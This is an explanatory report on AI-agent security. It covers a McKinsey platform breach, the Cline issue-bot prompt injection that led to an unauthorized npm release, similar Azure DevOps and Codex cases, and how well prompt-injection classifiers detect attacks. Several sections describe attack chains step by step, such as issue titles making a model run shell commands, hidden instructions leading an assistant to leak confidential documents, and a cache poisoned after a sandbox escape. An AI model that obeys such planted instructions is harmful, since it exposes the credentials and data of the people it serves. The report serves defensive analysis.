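OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) classes the case as an AI incident for a different reason, which is that an AI agent carried out the attack. This explanation is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. The attacker's use of an AI agent also has no bearing on what was wrong with Lilli, since a patient human tester could have found the same flaws.

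D'Angelo is right about the cause, but the only evidence for the larger effect is an inference about what an intruder could have done. The model played no part in the attack CodeWall demonstrated, so it was not a combined attack. Even if an intruder had rewritten a prompt, the attack would be a borderline case, like ShadowPrompt, because the model would have received the prompt through a trusted channel.

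Standards bodies are mostly extending existing practice to cover this. The US standards agency NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems and includes configuration settings among the components to protect. According to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, OWASP's list of risks for AI agents treats poisoned prompt templates as a supply-chain problem and recommends signed manifests, which are digitally signed lists of approved components.

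### Keeping the application from changing its own instructions

The simplest protection is to separate write permissions. The part of Lilli that saves searches needs to add records to the search history but does not need to edit system prompts, so its database account should have read-only access to them. The staff who maintain the prompts would use a different account, which the public-facing endpoints cannot reach.

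This works less well for instructions that users write themselves. CodeWall counted 384,000 AI assistants on the platform, and if employees created them, the application had to store the assistants' instructions. McKinsey could still have locked the central prompts and let each employee change only their own assistants.

A version history records each change to a prompt, who made it and when, so a company can restore the last good copy. The account whose changes it records must not be able to edit it, or an intruder using that account could alter the history along with the prompt. After a break-in, investigators can also use the history to quickly answer Iwry's question about altered behavior.

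Alerts tell staff when a prompt is changed outside the normal release process. They arrive after the edit has taken effect, so they shorten the damage but don't prevent it. CodeWall wrote that a modified prompt leaves no log trail, but Kiledjian considers this too absolute, since the trail depends on whether the company records database changes.

### Comparing a prompt with its approved version

A hash check can stop an altered prompt before the model reads it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even a tiny edit gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same code.

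Suppose the online shop's system prompt includes a rule about refunds, and an intruder adds one zero. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened.

| Version | Rule in the system prompt | How a classifier might read it | Fingerprint of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refer refund requests over $50 to staff. | Normal business rule | 7c1e 40a9 |
| Altered | Refer refund requests over $500 to staff. | Normal business rule | e25b 9f34 |

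A classifier has no grounds for flagging the second version, because another shop might use it legitimately. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, make the same point about filters in general. The hash check can reject this version without judging the rule. Before each conversation, the shop's software computes the stored prompt's hash, compares it with the approved hash, and refuses to use the prompt because the two differ.

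The approved fingerprint must be stored somewhere the intruder cannot write. If it is in the same database as the prompt, the intruder can replace both. Alternatively, the release system can digitally sign each approved prompt with a secret key, and the application can check the signature with a public key that cannot create new ones. Signatures also make updates easier. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that software that compares files with a list of approved hashes cannot distinguish a malicious change from a legitimate update, whereas a single certificate can be used to verify every properly signed version. An intruder could still restore an old signed prompt, so the signature should also cover a version number that the application checks.

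Several papers describe checks of this kind. *A2AS* (2025) proposes hashing each prompt and rejecting any mismatch before the model processes it. In an experiment in *Governable AI* (2025), the operating system refused to load a safety-rule file that the researchers had altered, and recorded the attempt. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a similar check for model files, which accepted the original and identified exactly the six components that an attack had changed. The paper notes that this check does not catch harmful content that someone signed at the source, a compromised signing system, or a change made after verification.

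In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), researchers signed the lists of requirements that AI agents passed to one another. Signing protected the lists from tampering in transit, but unsafe actions still occurred at a rate of 11.2 percentage points, all because of mistakes made before signing. A second person should therefore review each change to a system prompt before the release system signs it.

The Grok edit shows why the review and the hash check are both necessary. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its prompts, require a review of every edit and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Outsiders can then read the approved prompt, but only a comparison with the prompt in use can show that Grok is running it. That comparison won't catch an unreviewed edit if an employee can get it signed.

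A company also has to decide what happens when a check fails. If the assistant stops, an intruder can shut it down by changing one character. Falling back on a protected copy of the last approved prompt keeps it running, but staff still need to receive an alert and look for the intruder.

Hash checks suit system prompts because each prompt has a single correct version that rarely changes. Lilli's 3.68 million research passages are harder to protect. McKinsey could sign each passage as it enters the collection. The signature would expose later edits, but it would not show whether the original passage was accurate.

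## An issue-sorting bot that exposed Cline's software release credentials

On February 17, 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorized version of Cline, an AI coding assistant, through its official distribution channel, and users installed it. By contrast, security researchers found the flaws in Copilot, Agentforce, the Claude extension and Lilli, and no attacker is known to have used them.

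Eight days earlier, Cline had removed a bot that could have exposed its publishing credentials to anyone with a GitHub account. The intruder probably got in through that bot, but nobody has published proof.

### How Cline builds and publishes its software

Cline's developers keep their source code on GitHub, a website where anyone can read an open-source project and report a problem by opening an "issue". GitHub also runs automated jobs, called workflows, which can start on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new issue. GitHub carries out the steps the developers have listed on a temporary machine, which it then discards. One of Cline's workflows built and published a test version of Cline every night.

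A build needs a lot of third-party code, which is slow to download each time. Workflows can save it in a cache, a store that outlasts the temporary machine, and load it in a later run.

Cline publishes its command-line program on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. The release workflow uploaded new versions using a publishing token, a secret string that works like a password. Anyone with the token can publish under Cline's name from any computer. Cline also distributes extensions for code editors through other marketplaces, which have their own tokens.

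### From an issue title to the release workflow

On December 21, 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to each new issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, any GitHub user could start this workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands on the temporary machine that ran it. The company now considers this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

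| Stage | Boundary that should have held | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger starts the bot | Limit on who can trigger the workflow | Cline opened it to every GitHub user |
| The issue's title acts as an instruction | Separation of instructions and data | The workflow put the title directly into the prompt |
| The model runs the stranger's program | Limit on the model's tools | The model had a shell |
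| Altered files reach the release workflow | Separation of the two workflows | They shared a cache |
| A token for test versions publishes a normal release | Separate credentials for testing and production | The token was valid for both |
| The token still works after the repair | Revocation | Cline deleted a different token |

Cline had restricted the bot's workflow in other ways. It could edit issues and read the source code but not change it, and it held no publishing tokens. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, notes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the only secret the workflow exposed directly was the key for Anthropic's service.

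These limits stopped the bot's workflow from reading the publishing tokens, but not from changing files that the release workflow relied on. On GitHub, all workflows on a project's main branch could use the same cache, even if their developers had never set up caching. An attacker who controlled the bot's machine could replace the cached files. That night, the release workflow would load them and run the attacker's code on a machine that held the tokens.

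The release workflow checked a hash before it loaded saved files, but the configuration Khan published shows that the hash covered only the project's list of required packages, not the files themselves. The workflow could therefore load altered files saved under the correct label. A hash of the files' contents, like the one that can protect a stored system prompt, would have exposed the change.

Cline had been more careful with its production releases. Their workflow did not load files from the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each release. But someone with a stolen token could avoid both precautions by uploading a release outside Cline's workflow.

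Khan tested the first stages on a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted program in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many there were. The same model had resisted nearly all the attacks in Anthropic's browser tests, but Cline's workflow put the stranger's words directly in the prompt, and the planted request resembled the routine setup that build machines do.

### Thirty-nine days without an answer

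Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan sent three more messages over the next five weeks but received only a ticket number. On February 9, Khan published the findings, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

Cline also began to replace its credentials that day. It replaced the tokens for two editor marketplaces, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked an npm page listing the organization's tokens, which showed no active tokens because it did not include the exposed one.

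On February 10, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Khan passed this on, giving Cline another chance to notice its mistake, but Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, an article by the security vendor grith, says that Cline discovered its mistake on February 11. Cline's February 17 correction to Khan contradicts this, saying that the exposed token had remained active and that Cline should have investigated the warning more carefully.

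The intruder used that token to publish an unauthorized version at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorized one at 11:30, about eight hours after it went live.

### What the unauthorized version installed

The intruder added one script. When a user installed Cline, the script also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files. Cline's own program was identical to the previous version. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, although users had not agreed to install it.

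*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a report by the security company StepSecurity, considers the incident more serious. It warns that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service through which an attacker could control the machine, and cites a critical flaw in older versions. However, *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) found that the release did not install or start this service. The script also fetched the latest version of OpenClaw, which should already have fixed that flaw.

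The low rating reflects only what this intruder did. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the same kind of script could have stolen passwords from everyone who installed the release.

Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. The company compared the releases on all its distribution channels with its source code or build records and found no other unauthorized version. It also found no unauthorized changes to the source code and reported that nobody had accessed user data. The VS Code extension was nevertheless at risk until February 9, because the release workflow also held the tokens for publishing it. The plugin for JetBrains editors was safe because Cline kept it in a separate repository with its own credentials.

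### The figure of 4,000 machines

grith's headline says that the attack compromised 4,000 developer machines. The number comes from Likhith, who reported about 4,000 downloads. One developer may download a package several times, and automated build machines and security scanners download packages too. A download also doesn't prove that the installation script ran.

Plate reports that Cline's package was downloaded 418,545 times in the 30 days up to the attack, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Four thousand is therefore a believable download count for an ordinary eight-hour period, but it does not show how many people were affected. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the script did run on some machines, though Microsoft gave no number.

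### Did the intruder get the token through the bot?

Cline confirms that the bot put its tokens at risk and that the intruder used a token Cline had failed to revoke. But it says only that an attacker could have obtained the token through the bot. SafeDep says that the exact method of theft "has not been publicly confirmed".

Other accounts go further. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and grith both state as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found. The Hacker News first says it is unclear who was responsible, then writes that the chain Khan described is "exactly what happened". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the bot.

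The best public evidence comes from Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Bargury searched an archive of public GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened on Cline's real repository on January 28. The issue's title contained an injection closely resembling Khan's tests. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Khan denies owning the account.

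Khan later found that Cline's nightly releases had failed in unusual ways between January 31 and February 3, with signs that someone had altered the cache. The anonymous claim to have working credentials came on February 10, and the unauthorized release followed a week later. This sequence makes the bot by far the most likely route, and Khan also considers it the most obvious one.

The evidence is much stronger for the attempted injection than for the theft of the tokens, although Bargury expresses high confidence in the whole chain. Bargury could not recover the program that the issue told Claude to run. None of these reports includes a log that shows Claude running it or the tokens leaving the release machine, and none directly connects the account from January with the person who published the release in February.

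Bargury also concludes that the intruder was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. The same account had probed a test repository that another company set up for bug hunters, and OpenClaw did little harm. But responsible researchers do not normally install software on strangers' computers to demonstrate a flaw, so the motive remains uncertain.

The intruder did not get the idea from Khan's article, which was published 12 days after the issue appeared. Bargury thinks the intruder copied the technique from Khan's test repository, which was public at the time. Khan could have reduced this risk by testing in private. Khan had also first written to Cline 27 days before the issue appeared, so Cline had time to remove the risk by acting on the report.

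If the intruder did use the bot, the attack needed both the prompt injection and the shared cache. The model would not have run the program if it had ignored the instructions in the issue title, and separate caches would have kept the attacker's files out of the release workflow.

### How well the repairs address the causes

Cline removed its AI workflows for sorting issues and says that any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell, so a malicious issue title could not make the model run a program. Khan had suggested a less strict rule, under which the model could read files and make only the GitHub requests that sorting requires. Either rule would limit the bot's usefulness very little, because it can choose a label without a shell.

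Snyk also advises developers never to insert text from users directly into a prompt. This is difficult for a bot that has to read such text. The workflow could supply the issue title as a tool result, which some models give less authority, but the model would still have to read it.

Removing the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials is the more reliable fix. It doesn't rely on the model, and it would also stop an attacker who took over a less protected workflow by some other means. Khan estimates that it adds a few minutes to build time.

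Cline's list of changes does not include Khan's proposal to publish test versions under a separate name with separate credentials. The proposal would still be worthwhile for the editor extensions. Khan explains that their marketplaces tie each token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, so a token meant for test versions can also publish a normal release.

Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing, which replaces the stored token with a short-lived identity. When a release workflow runs, GitHub confirms to npm which repository and workflow it belongs to, and npm accepts the upload on that basis. npm also attaches an attestation, a signed record linking the release to its source code and workflow run.

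grith argues that this change alone would have prevented the attack, since a stolen token would have been useless. That is true only if npm no longer accepts tokens for the package. Plate concludes from the package's records that Cline had already set up trusted publishing but had not turned off publishing by token. grith says Cline was not using it at the time, but Likhith agrees with Plate and reports that all earlier legitimate releases had gone through it.

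A short-lived identity would also not stop an attacker whose code is already running inside the release workflow. That code could publish a version during the run, and the release would come from the workflow npm expects. Trusted publishing prevents a thief from keeping a credential and using it two weeks later. Keeping the cache out of the release workflow helps prevent hostile code from getting there.

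The attestations make an unauthorized release easier to notice. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the unauthorized Cline release 14 minutes after it appeared, partly because it had no attestation and came from a user account instead of the usual workflow. A scan for known malware would have found little, since OpenClaw is legitimate software. Plate recommends that developers check for missing attestations but adds that they need their installation tools to do it, because one project may depend on thousands of packages.

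Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the company Bloom Security found a flaw in trusted publishing itself. npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number. ForcedLeak had a similar weakness, where a browser trusted a domain name that no longer belonged to Salesforce. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report.

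Cline also now requires staff who revoke a credential to test it or match its fingerprint instead of relying on a management page. This check would have revealed the mistake on February 9, since npm would still have accepted the old token. It would not have prevented the theft, but would have given the thief far less time to use the token.

Cline was also setting deadlines for responding to security reports and planning to monitor the channels Khan had used. These measures would probably have helped the most, because the January 28 issue would have had no effect if Cline had read the report in the first week of January and switched off the bot.

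### AI agents in other build systems

Other companies have since had similar problems. In July 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's software for connecting AI assistants to Azure DevOps, a service where companies keep their code, build systems and internal documentation. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) explains how the researchers hid instructions in the description of a proposed code change. The reviewer could not see the instructions on the page, but the connecting software passed them to the assistant.

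When the reviewer asked for help with the change, the assistant used the reviewer's permissions to open a project that the attacker could not access. It then posted confidential documentation from that project where the attacker could read it. Microsoft already had a safeguard that marks outside text as data, but applied it only to some inputs, such as build results and documentation, and not to descriptions of code changes.

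This case shows a limit of Cline's rule against shell access, because an assistant that can read private documents and post comments can leak data without running a program on anyone's machine. Limiting the assistant to the project under review would have protected the other project whether or not Microsoft had marked the text.

A case at OpenAI was closer to Cline's. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) report that an issue-labeling bot gave them a route to the npm package of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Like Cline's bot, it passed text from the public to an AI agent. The researchers, who work for the security company Depi, say they gained control over what could be published in the package, which developers download millions of times a month. They describe what a real attacker could have done with a future release,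 and OpenAI allowed them to publish their findings.

OpenAI's bot ran in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do on its machine. Cline's post-mortem does not mention such a protection. Worty and Madder escaped OpenAI's sandbox and then used the cache to move toward the release, nine months after Cline had stopped using caches near its publishing credentials. In July, Ose and Steindler (2026) announced in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* that GitHub had changed both services to make such attacks harder. Projects still need to prevent their release workflows from using files that a public-facing bot can alter, in case the bot's sandbox fails.

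## How classifiers detect injected text, and how well

Cline's bot passed the title of every new GitHub issue directly to its model. A detector could have checked the title first and stopped the run if the wording looked like an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) calls such detectors the easiest defense to deploy, because they require no change to the model or the agent. The EchoLeak email got past a detector that Microsoft already had in place.

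Content-level detection uses a classifier to judge from the text itself whether an attack is under way. It stops many common attacks at very little cost. However, it also flags harmless text, and detectors with excellent published scores often do much worse on material their developers did not test.

### From text to decision

Suppose the online shop checks every product review before its assistant can read it. The software first splits the review into pieces short enough for the detector. Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small open models from Meta, processes at most 512 tokens at a time, or a little under 400 English words. Meta advises developers to divide longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel (*Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*). If the shop's software instead cuts the review off at the limit, the detector never scans the rest.

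The detector then computes features, which are measurable properties of the segment. A feature can be as simple as whether a certain phrase appears, or it can be one of several hundred numbers that a neural network calculates from the whole segment. The detector uses these features to produce a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the segment looks more like the attacks the detector learned from. For a long review, the software can keep the highest score of any segment, since one hostile sentence is enough for an attack.

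The developer chooses a threshold in advance. A review that scores 0.7 counts as an attack if the threshold is 0.5 but passes if the threshold is 0.9. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

Finally, the application can block a flagged review, strip out the flagged segment, or let the review through and alert the staff. Microsoft suggests that applications using Prompt Shields, its commercial detector, either block flagged content or send it to a person for review. Blocking gives the most protection but does the most harm when the detector is wrong, because an honest customer's review disappears or an agent cannot finish its task.

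### How many alarms are real

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks. Developers can measure the true and false positive rates on any labeled test collection, but precision also depends on how common attacks are in the application's own traffic. If a share *a* of all documents carry an attack, then

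precision = *a* × TPR / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

Attacks are usually rare, so precision, the share of flagged documents that actually carry an attack, is low. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 carry an attack, and its detector catches 95 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other documents. The detector then flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless documents, for a precision of about 0.9 percent.

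| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | About 100 |
| Precision | About 0.9% | About 49% |
| Staff time at one minute per alarm | 168 hours | A little over 3 hours |

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, just under 1 percent of its alarms would be real. At a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, about half the alarms are real, and one person could check all of them in a morning. The table assumes that the detector still catches 95 percent of attacks at the lower rate. In practice, raising the threshold to reach that rate usually makes the detector miss more attacks.

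Showing that a detector is this accurate also requires many harmless texts. If it flags none of *n* harmless texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (a one-sided 95 percent bound). Showing a rate below 0.01 percent therefore requires about 30,000 harmless texts with no false alarms. Many public tests use only a few hundred or a few thousand, so a company can't tell from a published rate of zero which column of the table applies to it.

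### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detectors look for fixed patterns, such as phrases that often appear in attacks. They need almost no computing power, and investigators can see exactly which pattern matched. But they miss attacks that are worded differently, and they flag harmless text that quotes or discusses an attack. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a small set of patterns caught only 3.5 percent of attacks in the main test, with no false alarms there. The same patterns flagged 23 percent of a set of harmless texts on security and related topics. Better patterns can catch more, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that pattern matching catches at most 35 to 45 percent of subtle indirect injections across three academic collections.

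A second approach uses embeddings. An embedding model converts a text of any length into a fixed number of values, and texts with similar meanings get similar values. The developer then trains a conventional classifier on the values of texts that people have labeled harmless or malicious. The classifier can catch an attack that rewords a familiar request. It can also mistake a question about prompt injection for an attempt at it, because the two have similar subject matter.

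Most downloadable detectors are small language models. Developers take a pretrained language model, often Microsoft's DeBERTa, and train it further on labeled texts so that it gives attacks high scores and harmless texts low ones. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 this way, using public collections, its own synthetic injections, and material from attacks on earlier versions. It also added a training penalty to keep the model from fitting the harmless examples too closely. Small models take word order and context into account, but they may learn shortcuts, such as treating the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack.

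A large language model can also act as a judge. The developer gives it the text and a written question, such as whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. Unlike most small classifiers, the judge can also consider the user's request. However, its answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested one model with four wordings. The least sensitive wording caught 11 percent of indirect injections, with a false positive rate of 1.4 percent. The most sensitive caught 93 percent, with a false positive rate of 18.9 percent, and it flagged 91 percent of the harmless emails in one collection.

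| Kind | Time per text | Attacks it tends to miss | Harmless text it tends to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | Negligible | Anything in new words | Text that quotes or discusses attacks |
| Embeddings with a conventional classifier | One call to an embedding model | Attacks that resemble ordinary requests | Text on similar subjects |
| Small fine-tuned model | About 5 to 90 milliseconds | Attacks in unfamiliar formats | Trigger words and unfamiliar formats |
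| Large model as judge | About 1 to 8 seconds | Attacks that its question does not cover | Depends on the question |

The times come from several studies on different equipment, so they are only a rough guide. The longest is 7.9 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), which measured 15 milliseconds for its own small model. At those speeds, checking a million documents one after another would take three months with GPT-4o and a little over four hours with the small model. More recent judges are faster. *PIShield* (2025) measured about one second for one of them, which was still nearly 90 times as long as the first version of Prompt Guard or a similar small model took.

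Splitting the judgment among several model agents does not remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *CourtGuard* (2025) compared this design with a single judge and found that it generally raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. On one collection of hostile emails, a single Llama judge caught about four times as many attacks as the multi-agent design using the same model.

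### An early test of embeddings

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (October 2024), Ayub and Majumdar tested the embedding approach on what was then a large dataset. They combined six public collections and removed duplicates, which left 467,057 prompts, 23.5 percent of them malicious. They trained on 80 percent of the prompts and tested on the rest.

The researchers tried three embedding models, which produced 384 to 1,536 values per prompt, with three conventional classifiers. The best combination was OpenAI's embedding model with a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on each case. It reached a precision of 0.867, recall of 0.870 and AUC of 0.764. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless texts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

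The detector probably caught far fewer than 87 percent of attacks, despite its reported recall of 0.870. The published figures fit together almost exactly if precision and recall are averages over both classes (attacks and harmless prompts), weighted by class size, and if the AUC was calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. If so, the detector caught about 56 percent of attacks and flagged about 4 percent of harmless prompts. In the example of a million documents, it would raise about 36,000 false alarms.

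Ayub and Majumdar also report that their classifier beat four public detectors, whose AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.59. The comparison favored their classifier because its training data came from the same collections as the test prompts. One collection accounted for 97 percent of the prompts before the researchers removed duplicates, so the test is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on text from other sources. The study also covered only direct injection. It is useful mainly as an early demonstration that conventional methods that need little compute can find some signal of injection in embeddings.

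### Harmless text with suspicious words

Also in October 2024, Li and Liu published NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks. They found these words by comparing how often each one appears in attacks and in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then narrowed the list to 113 words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 sentences with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked that all were harmless.

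NotInject contains no attacks, so any alarm a detector raises on it is a false positive. Li and Liu also used other datasets to measure how many real attacks each detector caught.

| Detector | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Attacks caught elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
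| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard 1 caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything, including harmless text. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged little and missed many attacks. A classifier's score on harmless text therefore means little without its score on attacks.

ProtectAI v2 misjudged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code. The researchers found that the model had focused almost entirely on the word "ignore". To find such shortcuts in InjecGuard, their own detector, they fed every token in the vocabulary to a trained version, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the biased tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7 to 12.7 percent, and the detector caught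 slightly more attacks than before.

Newer detectors do much better on this set. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* lists a false positive rate of 3.2 percent for Prompt Guard 2. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general safety models, and its own LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the sentences. Granite did worst, flagging 1.8 percent of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6 percent of those with three.

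False alarms remain a problem. Shire and Kim gathered 872 harmless prompts from public conversation collections, selecting ones that mentioned topics such as security, instructions or prompt design. The best detector they trained flagged 31 percent of these prompts, compared with 1.2 percent of the harmless texts in their ordinary test. This stress test doesn't estimate how often the detector would err in everyday use, but it suggests that false alarms could be frequent at a help desk for programmers or security staff, where such questions are routine.

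A different threshold would not have fixed this. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds while requiring an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 0.95. The lowest false positive rate on these prompts still averaged 23 percent, because the detector gave many harmless prompts scores near 1. Training the detector on additional harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on test prompts the researchers had written themselves, but many remained on the prompts from public conversations.

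### Tests on the text that agents read

Agents read some ordinary prose, such as product reviews and support tickets, but much of what they read is records, lists and short confirmations that tools return in formats meant for software. Liu tested fifteen detectors and two large-model judges on this kind of tool output in October 2026.

Liu took harmless examples from two benchmarks that simulate agents at work. AgentDojo covers tasks such as banking, travel and office work, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu could run the calls without a language model and collect the outputs. These outputs contained no attacks, so any alarm a classifier raised on them was false. Liu then planted published attack texts in the data, repeated the calls, and labeled every output that had changed as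 an attack. The study also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks.

The table gives false alarms at each detector's standard threshold. For the last three columns, Liu set the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1 percent of the harmless text in each benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
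|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company that chose its detector by the BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which would block most of its agent's tasks at the standard threshold. In one banking task, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming the user's password update. PIGuard gives the same scores as InjecGuard, so the training that reduced false alarms on trigger words did not prevent them on an unfamiliar format.

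False alarms also add up over a task. The AgentDojo tasks averaged about three and a half tool outputs, and one flagged output was enough to block a task, so ProtectAI v2 could block 69 percent of tasks while flagging 30 percent of outputs.

Prompt Guard 2 rarely raised a false alarm but missed between a third and nine tenths of the attacks. Fomin also found that it missed most indirect injections, with a true positive rate of 37 percent and a false positive rate of 0.4 percent. Shire and Kim measured the same true positive rate on their main test. Meta reports a true positive rate of 97.5 percent, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, on a private collection of jailbreaks.

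The difference comes partly from what Meta built the detector to find. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, which Meta dropped as too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 looks only for "explicit, known attack patterns" that try to override earlier instructions. Many indirect injections contain only a request, with no mention of earlier instructions. The narrower definition keeps false alarms low, but a developer who sees only the 97.5 percent figure could easily expect protection that Meta did not try to provide.

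Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, which Liu attributes to its training on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. It flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, but there were only 339 of them, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.9 percent. On τ-bench, it flagged 0.7 percent of harmless outputs. At that rate, the company with a million documents would still have about 7,000 false alarms to check.

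Liu could not include commercial services, so the study has no figures for Microsoft's Prompt Shields. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes Prompt Shields as a fine-tuned model that blocks malicious prompts in real time. It scans the user's messages and outside material, including tool responses, and tells the application whether it detected an attack. Microsoft calls an attack in outside material a "document attack". Results for other fine-tuned models vary too much to predict how well Prompt Shields will work, so customers should test it on their own text.

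### Why scores fall on new data

Researchers often split one pool of text at random into training and test sets, which lets a detector do well by recognizing where a text came from. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured this effect with 18 public collections containing about 105,000 texts. The detector was a simple classifier that read a language model's internal activity as the model processed each text. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same collections, and fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on a collection left out of training. With three other language models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

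Eleven of the collections were entirely harmless or entirely malicious, so a detector could classify their texts correctly just by recognizing the collection. One harmless collection consisted of business emails from the energy company Enron. A detector trained on it might learn that text laid out like a business email is safe, which is dangerous because attackers can send emails too. Another classifier identified a text's collection correctly 96.6 percent of the time, which shows that this shortcut was easy to find. Seven standard methods for reducing such shortcuts did not close the gap.

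PIGuard's training data also helps explain its success on BIPIA. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in the data, but none of the attacks used in the final test. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52 percent of the outputs containing those instructions and 56 percent of the outputs containing the other nine, so training on the instructions didn't help it detect them when the surrounding text was unlike its training data.

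Performance can drop similarly in languages other than English. Meta reports that the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 has an AUC of 0.995 in English but 0.942 across several languages, because its underlying model was trained mainly on English. The larger version, built on a multilingual model, loses almost nothing. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested its detector and warns that quality may vary in others. A shop that receives reviews in Polish or Arabic would have to run its own tests.

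A detector has more chances to be wrong on a long document. If it flags 1 percent of harmless segments and the software blocks a document when any segment is flagged, a harmless document of 20 segments has about an 18 percent chance of being blocked (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming the errors are independent. *PIShield* found extremely high false positive rates on long texts for several detectors that examine a language model's responses or internal states. Splitting a document into segments can also separate a sentence from the context that would show whether it is hostile. Overlapping the segments only partly prevents this.

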